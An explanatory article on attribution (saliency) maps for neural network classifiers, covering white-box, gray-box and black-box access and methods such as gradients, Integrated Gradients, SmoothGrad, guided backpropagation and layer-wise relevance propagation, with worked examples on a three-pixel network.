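# White-box and black-box attribution maps: how they show which input evidence drove a neural network's decision, and when to trust them

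## What an attribution map claims and what access it needs

An attribution map shows which parts of an input a neural network relied on for one output. If a network labels a photograph "cow", the map is an image of the same size, usually laid over the photograph in colour, and its brightest areas mark the pixels that supposedly produced the label. Attribution maps can also be made for text and measurements, with one number per word or reading, but most are for photographs and medical scans.

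People want such maps because no programmer wrote a rule they could look up to see how a neural network recognizes, say, a cow. The network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, over a large set of examples.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, x = (x1, ..., xN), which give the brightness of each pixel. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into another list, with one number per category. For example, the documentation of xaitk-saliency, a software package for making attribution maps, uses a network that turns a picture into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category. Nothing in this output links any of the numbers to a part of the picture. The number for a category is its class score, and the network's decision is the category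 with the highest score. Networks usually finish by rescaling the scores to add up to 1 so that they can be treated as probabilities. Here, "class score" means the number either before or after this rescaling.

An attribution method takes a network, an input and a chosen class, and returns a score for every pixel, R = (R1, ..., RN). Arranged in the shape of the image, these scores form the map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual colouring, with red for pixels that raise the class score and blue for pixels that lower it. Some methods drop the sign and show only strength. The terminology varies. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists seven names for much the same thing, not including "heat map" and "importance map".

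The choice of category changes the map. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a standard network a photograph of several sheep, and it predicted a cow as well as sheep. Their map for "sheep" covered the white animals, while the map for "cow" covered the one black sheep, perhaps because the training photographs contained few black sheep. Even for a single category, the question can be ambiguous. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" A patch of fur that counts towards both breeds helps answer only the first question.

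### Three things called attention

Attribution maps are also called "attention maps", a name that causes more confusion than the others. One source of the confusion is *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). It starts from a model of human vision in which a task-dependent signal travels down through the visual system and selects the most relevant neurons. The researchers sent a comparable signal down through a trained classifier, starting from one category, and called the result a top-down attention map. For the tag "father", the map settled mostly on the child in the photograph, so the classifier had probably learned to recognize fathers by the children next to them. Despite its name, this is an attribution map, because it is calculated after the fact to show what produced one class score.

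Unlike an attribution map, a human gaze map records where people looked and does not depend on any network. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) uses eye-tracking records made while people tried to identify the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs.

"Attention" also has a technical meaning in the transformer, a type of network that now handles both text and images. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, it computes a weight for each pair of tokens, which sets how much of one token's content flows into the other. These attention weights are easy to draw as a map, and people often do. But they only describe how content moves between tokens within a layer, and they are the same for every category, so they cannot on their own explain why "cow"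 scored higher than "sheep". Ayyar and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that shuffling the weights often leaves the prediction unchanged, but still think the weights hold a useful signal once they are filtered and tied to a category. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that in several modern vision transformers a few outlier tokens dominate the weights and obscure the meaningful regions, and recommends treating raw attention only as a qualitative picture.

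### White-box, black-box and gray-box access

Which attribution maps a person can compute depends on how much of the network they can access. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) divides attribution methods by this level of access.

A white-box method needs access to the network's weights, activations (the intermediate values that each layer produces) or gradients. The gradient gives the rate at which the class score changes as each input value changes slightly, and standard software computes it by working backward from the output. A team that has trained its own classifier has all of this. The calculation takes little computation, typically one forward and one backward run through the network.

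A black-box method needs only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. For example, a customer who pays to use a company's classifier may only be able to send pictures and receive scores. To make a map, the customer hides part of a picture, sends it again and sees how far the score falls. The customer hides that part with a mask, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that keeps some parts of the picture and dims or removes the rest. ("Mask" can also mean an attribution map cut off at a threshold, so that every pixel is either in or out.) Petsiuk and colleagues used up to 8,000 masked copies of a single picture in their experiments, which gets expensive when each query is charged for. Bargal and Zunino recommend the approach for testing proprietary models, and the xaitk-saliency documentation adds cases where security or a contract forbids access to the model's internals.

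Hiding part of a picture means replacing its pixels with something else, because a pixel cannot simply be absent. The replacement is called the baseline, and black, gray and blurred pixels are all common choices. A photograph with gray holes in it is off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the network may respond as much to the holes as to the missing content.

Gray-box access lies between white-box and black-box access. Muzellec and colleagues use the term for methods such as Grad-CAM, which take gradients from only the last layers and so produce rather coarse maps. For example, if the vendor of a diagnostic device exposed only the last few layers of its network, a hospital's engineers could run Grad-CAM on it, but not methods that trace the score all the way back to the pixels.

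Researchers do not always use "white-box" and "black-box" in the same way. Petsiuk and colleagues count Grad-CAM as white-box because it needs the model's internals. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply the words to the access a person has, not to the method, and see "many corresponding shades of grey". They class a model's output probabilities as grey-box information, whereas most black-box attribution methods assume that a numerical score is available. A customer whose interface returns only the winning label therefore has less information than the term "black-box" suggests. Casper and colleagues also observed that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had mostly had black-box access.

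Access limits which methods can be used, but someone with full access to a network can still choose a black-box method. They might want to, because Muzellec and colleagues found black-box maps slower to compute but more accurate on their tests, although other tests conflict.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The question of which pixels mattered can mean two things, and the correct answers can rank the inputs differently, as Ancona and colleagues show with a small financial example. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so C is $115,000. An extra dollar would add more to C in the second investment, which returns $10 per dollar, than in the first, which returns $1.05. But the first investment accounts for most of the predicted total, contributing $105,000 against the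 second's $10,000.

An attribution map can measure sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if part of the input changed slightly, and a network's gradient measures this. Contribution is how much of the score is due to that part of the input, which requires a point of comparison. For images, this is a baseline image. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, distinguishes the two by their units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output, so contributions can add up to the score but sensitivities generally cannot.

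Confusing sensitivity with contribution can seriously mislead people reading maps of images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) discusses a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the rooster would raise the score. A contribution map marks the red comb and wattle. Anyone who reads the sensitivity map as a list of evidence will wrongly conclude that the network treats yellow flowers as evidence of a rooster.

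Some writers therefore reserve the word "attribution" for contribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes the plain gradient as a sensitivity method, but still uses it to pick out a feature, say a low-pressure system. The researcher then strengthens that feature and checks whether the predicted winds rise as they physically should. But the wider usage is old. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), one of the first papers on the subject, used the gradient to rank pixels by their influence on the class score. "Attribution map" has covered both sensitivity and contribution ever since, so the reader has to check the method to know which one a map shows.

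A single map also cannot do both jobs. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this for a weak version of each requirement. The two conflict because even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 constants (one slope per input plus a fixed term), and a map with D numbers cannot represent them all.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires the map to show every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. A map is plausible if it matches what a person would expect to see highlighted. A map can have either property without the other.

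A common way to grade an attribution map is to have a person draw a box around the labelled object and check whether the highlights fall inside it. In the standard example of how this goes wrong, from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network labels a photograph of a car on a road "car" because of the road. The check then fails a map that correctly marks the road and passes one that wrongly marks the car. The road here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Grass plays the same role for cows, and a hospital's text marker on an X-ray can do so for a disease. The check is a poor one because it penalizes maps that reveal shortcuts, and finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to make a map.

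Plausibility also biases informal judgement. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose maps look the way they expect over methods that may follow the network more closely. For example, *SmoothGrad* (2017) complains that gradient maps look noisy and only roughly match the regions a person would pick. That may well be a defect, but it may also be an accurate picture of a network whose gradient is noisy.

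*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, suggests that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Its example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons, and believes it. Ayyar and colleagues, by contrast, rank plausibility equal to faithfulness because an explanation has to make sense to its users, and they measure it by comparing maps with human gaze. Agreement with human gaze is a reasonable standard for a display, but it is very weak evidence about the network.

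A reader can't tell from an implausible map alone whether the map is wrong or the network used unexpected evidence. Molnar ran several methods on a photograph of a dog guarding a book. A network had labelled the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM highlighted only the book, so either the map was wrong or the network had used the book.

The solution is to test the network separately from the map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, uses two measurements. The first tests the map by removing the pixels it ranks highest, then those it ranks lowest, and comparing the drops in score. The second tests the classifier without using the map. It paints over the lesion with an imitation of the surrounding tissue, records the drop in score, and subtracts the average drop for up to five patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.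 A positive result means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue, so a map that misses the lesion has missed evidence that the classifier uses. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe a network's reasons directly, so every test of faithfulness, including these two, is a proxy with its own assumptions.

### A network with three pixels

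A very small network makes these distinctions concrete. Its input is an image of three pixels, and its class score is

f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2).

The third pixel, x3, has no effect on the score. The all-white image x = (1, 1, 1) has a score of f = 1. Blackening either of the first two pixels alone leaves the score at 1, while blackening both lowers it to 0. Either of these two pixels is enough for the full score, so neither is necessary.

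The example's two-pixel core comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which used it to illustrate saturation, in which the class score no longer responds to small changes in the input that caused it. Real networks saturate too, often when they are most confident.

What should a correct map of this image contain? The third pixel should get zero on any account. For the other two, the answer depends on the question:

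- (0, 0, 0) is correct if the question is whether a small change to any pixel would matter. It is also correct if the question is whether blackening any single pixel would matter.
- (1, 1, 0) is correct if the question is which pixels would be enough by themselves.
- (1/2, 1/2, 0) is correct if the task is to divide the score fairly, with a black image as the baseline.

The last answer follows from three requirements that Sarpong and Commey (2026) list among the standard ones in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Interchangeable pixels should get equal shares (symmetry), a pixel with no effect should get nothing (dummy), and the shares should add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score (completeness). Here that difference is 1, so each of the first two pixels gets half. Splitting the score this way is the most natural reading of "how much of the score is due to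 this?" By that standard, a map of all zeros fails badly, because it gives the two pixels that produced the score the same value as the one that did nothing.

Even the fair division loses information, though. Sarpong and Commey give another example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, where both pixels must be white for any score. With a black baseline, each pixel of a white image again gets half the credit. Two equally bright spots on a map may therefore mean that the network needed both pixels, or that either one would have been enough. If the baseline's first pixel is already white, the second pixel gets all the credit. They conclude that when two maps disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed until someone has said what each was computing.

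## White-box methods based on gradients

The simplest white-box map shows the gradient as an image. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient, which has 150,528 values for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Measuring it from outside the network would be slow, because it would mean nudging each input number in turn and running the network again each time.

### How one backward pass gives the gradient

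The three-pixel network, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2), is small enough to work through by hand. One way to build it uses a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common component of image networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

- z = 1 − x1 − x2
- h = ReLU(z)
- f = 1 − h

For a dim image, x = (0.3, 0.4, 1), the forward pass gives z = 0.3, h = 0.3 and f = 0.7. The backward pass starts from the score and multiplies the rates of change at each step. Raising h lowers f at a rate of 1, so the signal at h is −1. The ReLU's input was positive, so small changes pass through it unchanged and the signal at z is also −1. Raising x1 lowers z at a rate of 1, so the gradient for x1 is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The same is true for x2, while the gradient for x3 is 0 because x3 has no connection to z. The full gradient is therefore (1, 1, 0).

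Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman turned this calculation into a map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near any particular image, a linear function whose weights are the gradient approximates it. They dropped the gradient's signs and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Dropping the signs makes sense for photographs because, as *SmoothGrad* points out, the gradient for "ball" has opposite signs for a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one.

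The team also used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition competition, although the network had not been trained on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for the system they had trained for the task and entered the year before, and 29.9% for the 2013 winner. So the maps often highlight the object, but this is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

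### Saturation and gradient times input

For the all-white image, x = (1, 1, 1), the forward pass gives z = −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the score is 1. A slight change in z would leave its output at 0, so the backward pass multiplies the signal by 0 at the ReLU, and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). The map is therefore blank, even though two pixels produced the whole score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this problem, called saturation, a fundamental weakness. If an image differs from the baseline in only one pixel and the two get different scores, they require that pixel to receive a nonzero value. The gradient fails this requirement even on the one-pixel function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

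An easy modification is to multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the score would change if the pixel were zero, which makes it a measure of contribution. For the dim image it gives (0.3, 0.4, 0), which adds up to the score of 0.7. But for the white image it gives (0, 0, 0), because the gradients are all 0.

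Gradient times input can also be far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but gradient times input is 10.1. *SmoothGrad* mentions two more problems, both with photographs. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Multiplying by the input also copies the photograph's edges onto the map, which makes the map look sharper even if the gradient has no edges.

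### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, is to look at the gradient on the way to saturation as well as at the end. Their method starts from a baseline image b, changes it gradually into the actual image x, and adds up the gradients along the way. The value for pixel i is

IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The point b + α(x − b) is the baseline when α = 0 and the image when α = 1. If the baseline is black, the point is the image at a fraction α of its brightness.

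The method satisfies completeness, so the values add up to f(x) − f(b). To see why, let g(α) be the score at point α of the path. As α increases, pixel i changes at the rate xi − bi, so the score changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σi (xi − bi) × ∂f/∂xi.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b). Integrating the right side one pixel at a time gives the sum of the IGi.

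The path from the black baseline to the white image runs through the points (α, α, α), where the three-pixel network's score is min(1, 2α). The gradient is (1, 1, 0) until α reaches 1/2 and (0, 0, 0) after that, so each of the first two pixels gets 1 × 1/2. The map is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is the fair division of the score.

For real networks, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral, and each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough points. With ten points on the three-pixel network, the gradient is nonzero only at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 (software treats the kink at 0.5 as flat). The map is therefore (0.4, 0.4, 0), which totals 0.8 instead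 of 1. With a hundred points, the map is (0.49, 0.49, 0), which totals 0.98.

Because the values are shares of a total, a user can add them up by group. Sundararajan and colleagues found that, for one molecule a chemistry network classed as active, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a related chemistry network, atoms of the same type received identical values even when their neighbours differed. This anomaly led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture, which had not mixed the features of atoms and pairs properly.

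Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, so it doesn't determine how the total is split among the pixels. On the three-pixel network, if the path brightens x1 fully before changing x2, the score reaches 1 before x2 changes. The map is then (1, 0, 0), which also adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because, they argued, it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and proves the method unique under four other sets of requirements.

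*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaces the straight-line path with one that brings in the least important pixels first. In its example of a flower pot, the resulting map has less noise outside the pot. The drawback, according to Sarpong and Commey, is that interchangeable pixels no longer always receive equal attribution.

### How the baseline changes the map

The choice of baseline can change a map completely. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale that a network classified correctly. With a black baseline, the map leaves out the black parts of the whale. A black pixel has xi − bi = 0, so the formula always gives it zero, whatever the network does with it. A baseline of another single colour leaves out pixels of that colour instead.

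The same article gives a medical example. A model has learned to predict danger when blood sugar is very low, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction.

There are several alternatives to a single colour, all with drawbacks:

- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail without introducing a new colour, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
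- An image of random noise has no systematic blind spot, but some of its pixels will happen to match the photograph, so the map needs averaging over many such baselines.
- Training images, again averaged over many draws, come closest to asking what the network would expect if it didn't know the pixel. This version, called expected gradients, needs more samples before the values add up properly.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. In the three-pixel network, a mid-gray baseline, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), already has a score of 1. The score doesn't change along the path from gray to white, so the map is (0, 0, 0). This map is correct as an explanation of the difference between the two scores, which is zero, but it would mislead someone who expected to learn which pixels produced white's score.

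Another problem with a black baseline is that most of the map can come from very dark versions of the picture, which are off-distribution. For the photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the score rose steeply at small values of α, where the picture is still nearly black, and then levelled off.

### SmoothGrad, VarGrad and SquareGrad

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad to deal with another problem, the speckled look of gradient maps of photographs. They gradually added a tiny amount of fixed random noise to a photograph. The picture looked the same to a person throughout, and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They concluded that the gradient at one exact point is less meaningful than its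 average over nearby points.

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each copy's pixels, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. *SmoothGrad* recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and found little visible change beyond 50 copies. The team also evaluated the method by eye on 200 random images, and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background.

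On the three-pixel network, adding noise with σ = 0.5 gives the white image a map that isn't blank. In the noisy copies, x1 + x2 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The sum falls below 1, where the gradient is (1, 1, 0), in about 8% of the copies, so the average gradient is about (0.08, 0.08, 0). This picks out the correct pixels, but the values are small and don't add up to the score. The paper also recommends far less noise. At σ = 0.2, only about one copy in 5,000 falls outside the flat region, so a run with 50 copies would almost always return a blank map. SmoothGrad therefore reduces noise in the map, but it helps with saturation only when the image is near the edge of the flat region.

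SmoothGrad's result depends on whether the software drops the gradients' signs before averaging. Sarpong and Commey show that if it keeps the signs, the result is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that image. If the software takes absolute values first, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

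VarGrad and SquareGrad use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad. VarGrad takes the variance of each pixel's gradient instead of its mean, and SquareGrad takes the mean of the squares. In the white-image example with σ = 0.5, they give about 0.07 and 0.08 for each of the first two pixels, hardly different from SmoothGrad. But if a pixel's gradient is large and the same in every copy, its variance is zero, so VarGrad leaves the pixel dark. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses two related methods, NoiseGrad, which adds the noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both the weights and the image.

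The noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input also creates noise in the map. A white pixel already has the maximum value, so half of the noisy copies make it brighter than white, a value that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, and puts their share at up to 12.6%.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures than any of these methods by changing the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper mainly about building image networks without pooling layers, introduced it to show which part of a picture activated a given unit deep inside the network. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, produced no recognizable shapes for the higher layers, so the researchers combined its backward rule with the ordinary gradient's.

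The rules differ only at the ReLUs. The ordinary gradient blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. For three ReLUs in one layer, the effect might be:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 2 | 3 | −1 |
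| Signal arriving on the backward pass | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary gradient passes on | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers discarded negative signals because these belong to units that lower the activation they wanted to visualize. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel is therefore prominent only if at least one unbroken chain of active units and positive derivatives connects it to the output. Many more pixels are exactly zero than in an ordinary gradient map. Positive and negative signals also cancel each other less than in an ordinary map, where this cancellation can leave neighbouring pixels with very different values.

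The sharper map is no longer the gradient of anything in particular. *Striving for Simplicity* calls it an "imputed version" of the gradient. It can be misleading, as the three-pixel network shows. In f = 1 − h, the signal arriving at the ReLU is always −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and returns (0, 0, 0) for every image, including the dim one whose true gradient is (1, 1, 0). But the same function can also be built as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). For the white image, both ReLUs are on, guided backpropagation discards the negative signal from the second one, and the map is (1, 1, 0). Guided backpropagation can therefore produce different maps for two networks that give the same score for every possible image.

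Discarding negative signals can also hide evidence against a category, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. In the *SmoothGrad* comparisons, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds, and was the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same photograph. One reason may be that the sharp edges come from the photograph. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the decision, and in later experiments, its maps barely changed when the network's weights were random.

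### Is the noise real?

If the speckle in a gradient map accurately reflects the network, smoothing destroys information. Kim and colleagues tested this by training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels. The patch couldn't help classify the images, and the network's accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps were still nonzero in that corner.

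Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, which seems slightly too strong. The gradient is exact by definition, so the network's score did respond to small changes in the patch. The experiment shows that a nonzero gradient doesn't mean the network found useful evidence there. Kim and colleagues also note that the result doesn't prove that all speckle is irrelevant.

Their own explanation is that networks don't filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass. Any feature that makes a ReLU's input positive gets through, and the gradient can then flow back along the same route. For 100 photographs, they masked background and object features inside the network, and masking the object features changed the decision more. But when they compared the two kinds by eye, the network seemed to let both through about equally often. In a larger network, they saw small background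 gradients in the upper layers grow as the backward pass multiplied them at each layer.

RectGrad lets the signal through a ReLU only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero gives guided backpropagation times the input. As the user raises the threshold, the map shows less of the evidence. In photographs of cabbage butterflies, a threshold that removed 80–90% of the units kept the butterfly and nearby flowers and grass, while one that removed more than 95% kept mainly the spots on the wings.

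### Tracing the noise to pooling and striding

Muzellec and colleagues found that the networks' architecture is another source of the speckle. They compared the maps using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Averaged over 1,000 images, white-box maps contained more high-frequency content than black-box maps, and this content came from the gradient.

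They first checked whether the gradient's fine detail carried information. The gradient predicts how the score will respond to a small change in the image, so they removed its high frequencies and measured how much worse the prediction became. Even severe filtering made little difference, but replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise made the prediction much worse. A map of zeros has no high frequencies either, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the filtered gradient's success. In further tests, smooth blobs at random positions also predicted the response poorly.

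To find out where the fine detail came from, the researchers examined the gradient at every layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The gradient's high-frequency content jumped and a checkerboard pattern appeared wherever the network reduced the size of its internal image. Networks commonly do this by max-pooling, which divides the image into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, or by striding, which moves a filter across the image in steps of two or more positions instead of one.

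Max-pooling and striding both leave gaps in the signal on the backward pass. In max-pooling, only the largest value in a block affects the output, so it receives the whole signal. With blocks of four, a signal of 0.8 becomes (0.8, 0, 0, 0) if the first value is the largest. Average pooling, which keeps the mean of each block, would spread it evenly as (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). In striding, some positions feed more outputs than their neighbours, and some may feed none, so the signal returns unevenly.

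Two comparisons support this explanation. The first used an untrained ResNet50, whose gradients had much the same high-frequency content, with jumps in the same places. An untrained network hasn't learned to rely on any pixels, so this part of the speckle can't reflect learned evidence. The second used average pooling instead of max-pooling, which considerably reduced the high-frequency content.

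In ResNet50, however, the researchers also replaced the strided filters, so that result can't separate the two causes. Better evidence against max-pooling comes from VGG16, an older network that shrinks its image only by max-pooling. The jumps appeared there too, whether or not the network was trained, and average pooling reduced them. Some high-frequency content remained in the modified ResNet50, and the researchers think striding may have caused it.

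Their correction, FORGrad (Fourier Reparation of the Gradients), applies a low-pass filter. It transforms the gradient into frequencies, deletes those above a cut-off and transforms the rest back into a map. A cut-off that is too high leaves the speckle, and one that is too low blurs the map until it no longer picks out the object. The best cut-off differs between networks and between methods, so for each combination the researchers tried a range of values on 1,280 photographs and kept the one that scored best on a test that removes and restores highlighted pixels. On other photographs, the filter raised most white-box methods' scores on the same test.

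The filter helped ordinary image networks more than vision transformers, as the explanation predicts, since transformers have no max-pooling. But the filter can only clean up a gradient that contains a signal. For the white image in the three-pixel network, the gradient is (0, 0, 0) both before and after filtering.

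## White-box methods based on relevance rules, feature maps and attention weights

Gradient maps go blank when the network saturates. Another family of white-box methods replaces the derivative with a rule that divides the class score among the units that produced it. These methods apply the rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, originally to compute how much single pixels contribute to an image classifier's prediction. The part of the score that reaches a unit is the unit's relevance, R. Suppose unit j receives activations a_i through weights w_ij, so that its total input is z_j = Σi a_i × w_ij, plus a constant called the bias. Unit j hands its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed to that total:

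R_i = Σj (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × R_j.

For example, suppose an output unit has no bias, input activations (2, 1, 1) and weights (0.5, 2, −1). The contributions are 1, 2 and −1, so the score is 2 and LRP gives (1, 2, −1). The third input counts as evidence against the class. The gradient is the list of weights, (0.5, 2, −1), so it doesn't reflect that the first input is twice as active as the others.

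The shares of a unit's relevance add up to the whole, so every layer has the same total relevance. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which adapted LRP to transformers, treats this conservation property as the defining requirement. A ReLU has only one input, so it passes its relevance down unchanged. Some relevance is still lost to biases and to ε, a small number added to the denominator to keep it away from zero.

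In a ReLU network without ε, the basic rule gives exactly gradient times input. Dividing both sides of the rule by a_i gives R_i / a_i = Σj w_ij × (R_j / z_j), which is the same sum that the backward pass uses to compute the gradient, and the ratio R / z is 1 at the output. The rule therefore fails on saturated inputs in the same way as gradient times input. For the white image in the three-pixel network, f = 1 − h with h = 0, so the whole score goes to the bias of 1 and the map is (0, 0, 0).

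Other LRP rules depart from the gradient by treating positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) sets out the αβ-rule, which scales the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. For the output unit above, it gives:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 4/3 | 8/3 | −2 | 2 |
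| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 2 |

All three maps conserve the score, so conservation alone can't tell a user which of them to believe.

### Excitation Backprop as a random walk

The last row of the table matches the result of Excitation Backprop except in scale. Zhang and colleagues started from Selective Tuning, a model of human vision in which neurons compete at every layer and the winner takes all. This produces a map with only two values, winner or loser, so they made the competition random to get a graded map.

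Imagine a walker who starts at the output unit for the chosen class. At each unit the walker picks one of its inputs at random, steps down to it, and continues to the bottom layer. A unit's value on the map is the probability that the walker passes through it, which Zhang and colleagues call the marginal winning probability. To reach unit i, the walker must first have reached some unit j above it, so

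P(i) = Σj P(i | j) × P(j).

The conditional winning probability P(i | j) is the chance of stepping from j to i:

P(i | j) = a_i × w_ij / Σk (a_k × w_kj) if w_ij is positive, and 0 if it is negative.

The sum in the denominator covers only inputs with positive weights, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the denominator is 0, the walk stops there. The formula favours inputs that are active in this image and that unit j has learned to respond to. For the output unit with input activations (2, 1, 1) and weights (0.5, 2, −1), the positive products are 1 and 2, so the map is (1/3, 2/3, 0).

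The software computes each layer's probabilities exactly from those of the layer above in a single backward pass, without simulating the walk. ReLU and max-pooling layers need no new rule, because the walker can move from each unit to only one unit in the layer below.

The formula assumes that activations are never negative, since negative activations could produce negative probabilities, and that a stronger activation means the unit has detected its feature with more confidence. ReLUs guarantee the first assumption. The tanh function, common in networks that process sequences, can go as low as −1, so its activations need shifting up by 1 before the formula applies. Bargal and Zunino avoided this problem in their version for video by using ReLUs instead, and they normalized the probabilities across time as well as space.

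Pixels can also violate the first assumption, because image networks usually subtract the average brightness from their input. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped the walk at a layer inside the network, added up the probabilities of all units at each location, and enlarged the result to the size of the photograph.

### Contrastive maps

In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain Excitation Backprop map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Many units deep in the network respond to any large animal, and the method's random walk passes through them whichever animal class it starts from.

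Zhang and colleagues corrected this by adding a dual "not elephant" unit, which has the same inputs as the elephant unit but the sign of every weight reversed. They computed a map for each unit, subtracted the dual unit's map from the elephant unit's, and set negative results to zero. In the example above, the dual unit has weights (−0.5, −2, 1), so its map is (0, 0, 1).

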